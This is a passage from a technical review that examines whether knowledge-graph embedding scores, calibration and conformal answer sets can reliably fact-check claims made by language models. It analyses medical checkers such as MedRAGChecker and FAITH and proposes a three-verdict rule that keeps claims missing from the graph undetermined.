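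The probability that a missing claim is true can therefore be above or below its calibrated score, depending on completeness. In this example, the graph records 850 of 933 true answers, or 91%. If c is 0.5 or less, the formula for missing triples always gives a probability above the score, as it did for the award with a score of 0.20.

Safavi and colleagues give other reasons for the remaining error. A query restricted to missing triples may have no right answer, while every query used for calibration had one. They also think better false triples in the calibration data might help. And judging some relations takes knowledge that the graph's structure does not supply. After calibration, DistMult gave a probability of 0.958 to a triple that connected the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto to a Mario game through a relation meant for architects. More data about a relation did not guarantee better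 probabilities. The error was under 4% for the relation between a language and the countries where it is spoken, which appears in about 0.15% of triples. It was over 10% for the relation between a place and another place it contains, which is 15 times as common.

A fact checker mainly needs to know whether low scores identify false claims. This experiment can't show whether they do, because nobody labelled predictions that scored below 0.80. The task also differs from checking a claim, because asking which relation connects Lorentsen and Bergen assumes that one does.

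Human labels are expensive, and several later studies have used cheaper substitutes. The tests of KGE Calibrator used the closed-world assumption, and Shihab and colleagues relied mostly on triples they had hidden and on constructed sets of true and false triples. These designs allow much larger tests, but they do not measure how often real unrecorded claims with a given score are true.

#### Showing the probabilities to people

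Safavi and colleagues also tested whether calibrated probabilities help people complete a graph. They trained ComplEx on 86,376 Wikidata triples about writers and calibrated it with Platt scaling. Participants saw two entities and chose the relation between them from the model's top five. For Ursula K. Le Guin and the Locus Award for Best Science Fiction Novel, the options included "won the", "was born in" and "died in". One group of 226 saw only the options, and another of 202 also saw the model's probability for each.

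The people who saw probabilities chose correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the others, and took about 32 seconds per question instead of 37. The model's top choice was right only 63% of the time, so they did not simply follow it. The gains are small but useful for work that people have to do anyway. No group saw uncalibrated scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from calibration. The right relation was always among the five options, so nobody had to recognise that a claim was false.

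### Answer sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction sets its threshold using only correct answers, so it doesn't have to label missing triples as false. It gives a set of possible answers rather than a probability, and the set should contain the correct answer in, say, at least 90% of cases. *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) applied it to six embedding models.

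The method keeps some recorded triples out of training and measures how badly each one fits the trained model. With TransE, this measure can be the distance between the tail's vector and the sum of the head and relation vectors. If there are n held-out triples and the permitted error rate is ε, the threshold is the kth smallest of their distances, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. The answer set for a new query contains every entity whose distance is at most that threshold.

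Suppose the distances for nine recorded birthplaces are 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1 and 4.7, and the permitted error rate is 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-smallest distance, 3.1. If the distances for Lorentsen are 1.2 for Oslo, 1.9 for Bergen, 2.8 for Trondheim and 3.6 for Stavanger, her set contains the first three cities but not Stavanger.

If the new query comes from the same source as the nine recorded ones, the distance of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the model, but a poor model needs larger sets.

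In the experiments, the conformal sets contained the recorded answer about 90% of the time, as intended. On FB15k, sets built by adding entities until their softmax probabilities reached 90% contained the answer only 28% to 73% of the time. Platt scaling raised this to between 84% and 90%, but the sets then averaged hundreds or thousands of entities. The best conformal sets for each model averaged between 28 and 73 entities on FB15k, out of nearly 15,000. On WN18, an older and easier version of the WordNet data, they averaged only one or two for most models. Both datasets contain many pairs of triples that state the same fact in opposite directions, which makes answers easier to predict, so sets on a typical graph would probably be larger.

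A checker could flag any claim whose answer is outside the set. If the guarantee held, it would flag at most about 10% of true claims. But the guarantee does not limit how many false claims fall inside the sets, and a plausible wrong city can easily be one of 28 answers. Many flags could also be wrong when most claims are true. If 95% of claims are true and the checker flags 10% of those, only 34% of its flags would be right, even if it also flagged every false claim.

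#### A guarantee for each relation

Average coverage of 90% can hide failures on individual relations. If 95% of queries concern relations with 94% coverage and the other 5% concern a relation with 14% coverage, the average is still 90%. Rare relations have too few triples for the obvious solution, which is to set a separate threshold for each relation. With five calibration triples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold would be the sixth smallest of five distances, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every entity. Avoiding this requires at least nine triples.

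*Predicate-Conditional Conformalized Answer Sets for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhu, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) combines each rare relation with the common relation whose learned vector is most similar. It also excludes entities below a certain rank, which makes the sets smaller. For TransE on FB15k, using one threshold for all relations left coverage for individual relations about 13 percentage points from the target on average, with 374 entities per set. Using a separate threshold for each relation reduced the gap to 2 points but enlarged the sets to 583 entities. The new method had a gap of 3 points and 78 entities per set.

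The gain was less clear for other models. With ConvE, the gap fell from 10 points to 3, but the sets grew from 91 entities to 429. The revised guarantee is also slightly weaker, and it applies to each combined group of relations, so a rare relation in a group could still have poor coverage. A guarantee for every individual query would require further assumptions about the data.

#### Claims chosen by a language model

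The guarantee may not hold for a language model's claims, because they do not come from the same source as the calibration triples. Those triples come from the graph and are mostly about entities that editors have described well, but a score is most useful to a checker when the claim is missing from the graph. If every true fact were equally likely to be recorded, the recorded and unrecorded facts would be interchangeable, and the guarantee would extend to both. Elkan and Noto make the same assumption, and it fails here for the same reasons.

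Suppose the sets contain the right birthplace for 90% of well-known scientists but only 60% of obscure ones. A checker used mainly for obscure scientists would flag up to 40% of the true claims about them. The checker could also flag fewer true claims than expected, since a language model may mostly state facts that are easy to predict. Calibrating on a sample of the model's own claims that people have confirmed, with a separate threshold for each kind of claim, would be better. The guarantee would then apply to new true claims from the same model, as long as neither the model nor the questions changed much.

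### Penalising claims with little support

A simpler idea is to distrust a score when the training graph has little relevant data. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (Lee, 2025) tests a penalty that adds 0.5 if the head has never appeared as the head of the relation, and another 0.5 if the tail has never appeared as its tail. The claim about Lorentsen would get a penalty of 0.5, because the graph has no birthplace for her but lists Bergen as the birthplace of other people.

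Lee proposed such a penalty in an earlier version of the paper. The new tests apply it to predictions by ComplEx and measure the error AUROC, which is how often a wrong prediction has a higher penalty than a correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Graph | Accuracy, weaker → stronger ComplEx | Error AUROC, weaker → stronger ComplEx |
|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 10% → 44% | 0.689 → 0.364 |
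| CoDEx-S | 14% → 46% | 0.729 → 0.430 |
| WN18RR | 37% → 45% | 0.768 → 0.634 |

With the weaker model, the penalty helped identify errors on all three graphs. With the stronger model, the penalty's link to errors reversed on two of them, so a checker that relied on it would have trusted the better predictions less. Several parts of the training changed at once, so the experiment does not show which one caused the reversal.

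The results for heads and tails help explain this. On FB15k-237, the weaker model often chose a tail that had never appeared with the relation, which was a good sign of an error. Such choices made up 56% of its predictions but only 9% of the stronger model's. Among the stronger model's remaining predictions, the error rate was 29% when the head had never appeared with the relation and 71% when it had. One possible reason is that a head with recorded answers often belongs to a relation with many values, such as a person's awards, and the tested answer is one of the less predictable ones. The penalty treats an unseen head and an unseen tail as equally bad, although here an unseen tail was associated with more errors and an unseen head with fewer.

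The reversal also depends on how the comparison weights relations. It persisted when Lee compared only predictions with the same relation, but when every relation had equal weight, the AUROC was 0.551 on FB15k-237 and 0.565 on CoDEx-S, slightly better than guessing. A prediction counted as an error in these tests if it did not match a recorded answer in the test data, so some errors may be true facts missing from the data. The results are a reason not to use a fixed penalty, but they do not measure how well missing support identifies falsehoods.

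Counts of how often each entity appears in each role were more useful when a program learned from labelled predictions how much weight to give them. Adding the counts to a program that already used the relation and the model's confidence improved the ranking of errors in all 18 comparisons. The gains with the stronger model were small. On CoDEx-S, the counts gave about four more correct answers among the 939 predictions that the program ranked as most likely to be correct.

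For Lorentsen's birthplace, the head count is zero for both Bergen and Trondheim, so it can't help decide between them. The tail count can differ, but it only shows which city has more recorded natives.

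## Results on language model answers

Most of the tests described so far used triples that researchers took from a graph or made by altering recorded ones. Fewer tests have used claims that language models wrote. MedRAGChecker, the medical system built by Ji and colleagues, comes close to the original proposal because one version scores claims with TransE.

### A medical checker with two graphs

Ji and colleagues had three medical language models answer questions from four collections, using passages retrieved by a search. The models, Med-Qwen2-7B, Med42-Llama3-8B and Meditron3-8B, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use. A text checker estimated the probability that the passages supported each claim. A graph then supplied a second score, and a formula combined the two.

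With DRKG, the drug-repurposing graph, the second score starts from a sigmoid of the negative TransE distance, −d, so it has the ceiling of 0.5 described earlier. At a distance of 2 it is only 0.12. The system then adds a measure of how well the claim's wording matches the names in the graph:

graph score = (1 − α) × sigmoid(−d) + α × name match.

Only the name match can raise the score above 0.5. A good match suggests that the software found the right entities, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. A false claim about two well-matched drugs gets the same bonus as a true one.

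In a sample of 100 claims that the software linked to DRKG, people judged the head entity correct in 78%, the tail entity in 76% and the relation in 89%. A triple is correct only if all three parts are, so TransE scored the wrong triple for at least 24% of these claims.

The other graph, BioPortal, has no embedding model, so only the DRKG results test link prediction. A claim scores 0.9 if one of BioPortal's medical vocabularies directly relates its two entities, 0.8 if a link between vocabularies connects them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share broader categories. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the direct search covers both indications and contraindications and does not check that the recorded relation matches the claimed one. A recorded contraindication could therefore count in favour of a claim that the drug treats the disease.

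#### How the two scores combine

The formula works with log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(combined) = β × logit(text) + (1 − β) × logit(graph).

The recommended β is 0.7, which gives the text checker more weight. The combined probability always lies between the two inputs, so even a perfect TransE fit can lower a claim's probability. With no name match added, a perfect fit has a graph score of 0.5, which lowers a text checker probability of 0.93 to 0.86. A low graph score can also raise the probability of a claim that the text checker rates even lower. For example, 0.10 from the text and 0.30 from the graph combine to give 0.14.

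The aspirin example, which combines 0.93 from the text and 0.05 from the graph into 0.18, is inconsistent with these settings. With a β of 0.7, the formula gives 0.72, so the system would accept the false claim at its recommended threshold of 0.5. A result of 0.18 requires a β of about 0.26, far below the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that Ji and colleagues call robust.

They also tested a gate, which applies the formula only if the text probability is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. Otherwise the text probability is left unchanged. They did not report results with the gate for DRKG because its TransE scores cluster below 0.3, so almost every claim would meet the graph-score condition. The ceiling of 0.5 probably contributes to this clustering. An optional step removes the ceiling by stretching the graph scores to fill the range from 0 to 1. This step is not calibration in the sense used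 earlier, because it uses no information about which claims are true.

#### What adding a graph changed

The table shows the share of claims that the system labelled contradicted, with the small models as text checkers. The averages in the last row are recalculated from the three rows above.

| Model that wrote the answers | Text only | With DRKG | With BioPortal, no gate | With BioPortal and gate |
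|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Average | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

DRKG nearly doubled the share for Meditron3 and halved it for Med-Qwen2. Ji and colleagues attribute DRKG's poor results to its lower coverage (62.7% of claims, with 94.2% for BioPortal) and say the uncovered claims produced false contradictions.

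This explanation doesn't fit their own method, in which a claim keeps its text verdict if the software can't link it. It also doesn't explain why DRKG had opposite effects on Med-Qwen2 and Meditron3, since it covered similar shares of their claims (56% and 57%, averaged over the four collections). Wrong links and low TransE scores on covered claims seem more likely causes of the extra contradictions.

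The two graphs also use different scoring rules, and only BioPortal had the gate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. Without the gate, their averages differ by just 0.7 percentage points.

The headline figures show a much larger gap, with 34.2% of claims contradicted using DRKG and 25.2% using BioPortal. But the DRKG figure and the text-only figure of 29.2% match the detailed results only if those include a fourth model, PMC-LLaMA-13B, which Ji and colleagues say they left out of the main comparison because it produced degenerate output. DRKG raised PMC-LLaMA's share of contradicted claims from 57.3% to 73.4%, which accounts for much of the headline increase from 29.2% to 34.2%.

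The results for the gate are also hard to explain. The gate opens only when the graph score is lower than the text probability, so it can only reduce support for a claim. Yet with the gate, the share of supported claims rose for all three models, and the share of contradicted claims fell. Some other step must have caused this, perhaps the one that converts the combined probability back into three verdicts. The 9.1% for Med-Qwen2 may be a misprint for 19.1%, because according to the accompanying text, the gate lowered the share by at most 2.4 points. When GPT-4.1 did the text checking, the average was 20.2% without a graph and 20.0% with BioPortal and the gate.

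Even reliable figures of this kind would not show whether the checker's verdicts were right. Ji and colleagues treat a lower share of contradicted claims as an improvement, but the share would also fall if the checker missed more false claims.

#### The human check

Ji and colleagues had two people judge claims on which the text-only and combined verdicts differed. They report that people agreed with the combined verdict 69.8% of the time and with the text-only verdict 63.4% of the time. These rates can't both be correct, because two different verdicts on one claim can't both match the same human label. The rates can add up to at most 100%, but these add up to 133%.

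The appendices do not resolve the problem, because one gives the sample as 86 claims and another breaks down 199 such claims by type. They also show that people had to judge each claim from the retrieved passages alone. In the aspirin example, those passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, so a person following the instructions could not have used the medical knowledge that the graph was supposed to add. Neither agreement rate is therefore good evidence that the graph improved the verdicts.

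The study also found that DRKG's verdict matched the text checker's on only 41% to 46% of the claims DRKG covered, depending on the collection. The two therefore disagreed on at least 54% of these claims. At least one was wrong each time they disagreed, so one of the two checkers must have been wrong on at least half of that share, or 27% of the claims.

### Paths in place of embeddings

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a checker called FAITH on answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical text. FAITH uses UMLS, a medical graph with 3.4 million concepts and 23 million relationships. GPT-4o extracts the claims from each answer, and software links their entities to UMLS and finds the shortest path between them. If an entity has no match, FAITH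 labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the answer's score.

The score for a path is

S / (Σ e^(100 × PRᵢ)/uᵢ + 1/u_last).

S is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. The sum covers the entities between the two ends of the path. PRᵢ measures how central each entity is in the graph, and uᵢ measures how closely the relation leading to it is associated with the claimed relation. The term u_last measures this association for the final relation. If S is 0.9 and every u is 1, a direct link scores 0.9, a path through one obscure entity scores about 0.45, and a path through a general entity with a PR of 0.01 scores 0.24.

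For 16 questions, twenty British clinicians rated answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, higher than that of any other method tested. Because there were at most 48 different answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.8. Part of the correlation may also reflect differences between the three sources, since clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama 3.1's lowest.

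A correlation for whole answers doesn't show how often the verdicts on single claims are right. Zhou and colleagues also asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they had rated below the top factuality score. That claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring ones in 83.6% of cases. This would be impressive if an answer had 30 claims, but if it had eight, picking five at random would include the marked claim 63% of the time.

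FAITH does not use link prediction, but the study included TransE as a baseline, using the same entity-linking software. On average, TransE gave similar scores to the answers of all five models, while FAITH consistently separated them. The comparison could not show whether TransE ranked claims usefully within an answer. Still, the result is not encouraging, and it is some of the most direct evidence on how embedding scores perform on language model answers.

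The researchers also tested how much the graph's quality affected the results. Deleting a random 20% of the entities or adding 20% false links made the results worse, but the researchers do not report the same harm from deleting 20% of the links. Real gaps are concentrated among obscure entities, so random deletion probably understates the effect of missing facts.

### Giving graph embeddings to a language model

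The embedding model can instead choose information for a language model, which then gives the verdict. Abuanza Ubaque, Rincon-Yanez and O'Sullivan, in *Injecting Knowledge Graph Embeddings into RAG Architectures*, tested this on news articles rather than language model answers. They built a graph from articles already labelled true or fake, and trained TransE and RotatE on it. For each entity in an article, the software found the entities with the most similar vectors and used the embedding model to predict the most likely relation between them. GPT-4o then used the results to judge the article.

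Abuanza Ubaque and colleagues rated the output on six criteria, including accuracy and traceability. The baseline averaged 3.4. TransE raised the average to 4.0 with one method of building the graph and about 3.8 with another, while RotatE lowered it to 3.2 and 3.0, respectively. The published totals for the second method appear to be swapped, so these averages come from the individual ratings. The ratings aren't error rates, and the researchers leave measures such as F1 to future work. They also say that every version often misclassified false news.

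This design is risky for checking a claim like Hedda Lorentsen's birthplace. If the software queries an embedding model for the most likely relation between Lorentsen and Bergen, the model will return one even if she had no connection with the city. If it returns "born in", GPT-4o receives a guess in the same form as a recorded fact. A safer version would label every predicted triple as a prediction.

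In their tutorial and survey *Trust-Informed Large Language Models via Word Embedding-Knowledge Graph Alignment*, Ecker and Allen cover ways to align a language model's word vectors with those of a knowledge graph. They hope the model could then judge how believable a statement is without consulting an outside source, which would avoid delays and network failures. But a checker inside the language model would no longer be independent of it. The paper doesn't provide test results for this use.

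### Comparisons with text retrieval and tests on newer models

The best comparison would run a link-prediction checker and a text-retrieval checker on the same claims, with people deciding which claims are true, but none of these studies does this. Ji and colleagues compare their system with RAGAS and RAGChecker, two tools that check answers against retrieved text. On Med42's answers to consumer health questions, their system rated 82.5% of the claims as supported, compared with 74.9% for RAGAS and 70.8% for RAGChecker. These percentages do not show which tool was most accurate.

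FAITH's scores correlated more strongly with clinicians' judgements than those of FActScore, which checks claims against retrieved text. This result supports using paths through a specialist medical graph, not embeddings. FActScore was also designed to use Wikipedia, which has less specialist medical content than UMLS. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises comparisons of passage search and graph-based search. Passage search did as well or better on questions about single facts and details, while graphs helped when an answer required combining several facts. A birthplace is a single fact, so these results would favour passage search for Lorentsen, as long as someone has written about her.

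The medical tests used models that are now old or were small. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested 20 models in September and October 2026, including several released that year. They checked the answers with text retrieval instead of link prediction. They asked each model to list all the facts it could about a subject as triples. For each subject, they collected its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A search selected ten passages for each triple, and another language model, Gemma 4 26B, checked whether the passages supported it. The table shows the results for three models at medium reasoning effort.

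| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.7% | 8.1% | 12.2% |

Across all 20 models, birthplaces, dates of birth and nationalities were among the most frequently contradicted relations, so a checker for biographies would have real errors to find. But every subject had a Wikipedia article and at least ten statements in Wikidata, so the study would have excluded someone as obscure as Lorentsen.

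Giordano and Razniewski also tested the text checker. It accepted 91.5% of triples taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2% after they replaced each tail with one from another subject's triple with the same relation. The embedding models in the CoDEx tests made more mistakes on plausible false triples, but those triples were harder, so the figures do not show that text retrieval is better. In a small sample, people agreed with the text checker on 84% of triples.

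The missing comparison is now fairly easy to make. Giordano and Razniewski released 387,732 triples with verdicts, and the subjects in their main collection are linked to Wikidata. Researchers could train an embedding model on Wikidata, link the relations and tails, and test whether contradicted triples score lower than supported ones. People would have to check a sample of the verdicts, since Gemma's mistakes would otherwise be counted as the embedding model's errors.

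When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 invented subjects, GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43. A standard embedding model has no learned vectors for these subjects, so it could not score the triples or detect that the subjects were invented.

### A rule with three verdicts

Given these results, a plausibility score should not decide a verdict by itself. A more defensible rule uses recorded facts for verdicts and scores only for setting priorities:

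1. If the software can't confidently link the claim to the graph, the claim is undetermined.
2. If the graph records the claim, the claim is supported.
3. If a reliable recorded fact contradicts the claim, the claim is refuted. The fact must rule the claim out, for example because the relation allows only one value.
4. In every other case, the claim is undetermined, however low its score.
5. Among the undetermined claims, the score helps decide which to check next.

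In the third step, recorded facts include explicit negative statements and statements that a list is complete. "Supported" and "refuted" describe what the graph records, which can be wrong.

Many checkers have no separate verdict for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *DARE* (2026) describes a graph checker that labels every claim either supported or refuted. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any statement that the evidence contradicts or does not support. Good results on such labels would not show that a checker can tell a false claim from one that is missing from the graph.

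In Saeed and Razniewski's audit of GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims about subjects it covered, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undetermined. A checker that counted undetermined claims as false would have marked about 32% of the claims false.

Under the rule, the answer's claims about Lorentsen's nationality, profession and employer are supported because the graph records all three. The dates of her employment are undetermined because the graph has no dates for it. The verdict on her birthplace depends on her entry.

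| Birthplace in Lorentsen's entry | Verdict on "She was born in Bergen" |
|---|---|
| Bergen | Supported |
| Trondheim | Refuted |
| Norway | Undetermined |
| None | Undetermined |

Her actual entry has no birthplace, so the claim is undetermined whether it scores 0.05 or 0.95. The score would affect how soon someone looked for an obituary or university record that names her birthplace.

Using a score only to choose which claims a person looks up first limits the damage when the score is wrong. Suppose a checker leaves 200 claims undetermined, 20 of them are false, and a person has time to look up 50. A person who picked 50 at random would find 5 false claims on average. If half of the false claims are among the 50 with the lowest scores, a person who started with those would find 10. If the scores are unrelated to whether the claims are true, the person would still find about 5. A checker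 that rejected the 50 lowest-scoring claims without review would remove 40 true claims along with the 10 false ones, even when the scores are useful.

A misleading score can do worse than chance, for example if a language model often guesses Oslo and the embedding model gives Oslo high scores. The person should therefore choose some of the 50 claims at random. Checking these would show whether the order is useful and supply the labelled claims needed for calibration. Scores for different relations also need correcting for completeness before anyone compares them.

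### The objection that too much stays undetermined

One objection to this rule is that it would leave most claims about obscure subjects without a useful verdict. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that only 43% of the subjects in a graph built from GPT-4.1's knowledge are in Wikidata. For GPT-5.1, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* reports that about 63% of a sample of 1,000 entities are in Wikidata. Wikidata has a birthplace for 36% of the people it includes. If the 63% and 36% both applied to the people in a language model's answers, Wikidata could settle only about 23% of claims about birthplaces. Users may start to ignore a checker that so often fails to reach a verdict.

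This is a serious practical problem. Using scores to force a verdict would add no information about Lorentsen's birthplace to the graph, and the user would no longer know that the evidence was missing. It is better to look for more evidence. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system that consults a graph first and searches the web when the graph contains too little. The paper criticises most earlier graph-based methods for assuming that the graph contains all the evidence needed. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, where the checker could draw on many web documents, only 7% to 12% of the triples from the three models in the table stayed undetermined. Those subjects were better documented than Lorentsen, so the share would probably be higher for people like her.

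Some users can't wait for more evidence. A hospital, for example, might reasonably decide not to show patients any claim that its checker could not confirm. It can make that decision based on acceptable risk, without calling the claim false. The software should record the claim as undetermined, so that nobody later treats its absence from the graph as evidence of an error.

The objection is stronger for facts that are easy to predict. If a graph records that someone was born in Bergen and worked in Norway all their life, a claim that they were Brazilian is probably false, even if the graph has no nationality for them. The rule leaves this claim undetermined, although the score may be quite informative. In such cases, a checker could show a probability next to the verdict if people had tested how accurate those probabilities were for that relation, using claims from the same language model.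 For birthplaces of little-known scientists, the score might well add almost nothing in such a test.
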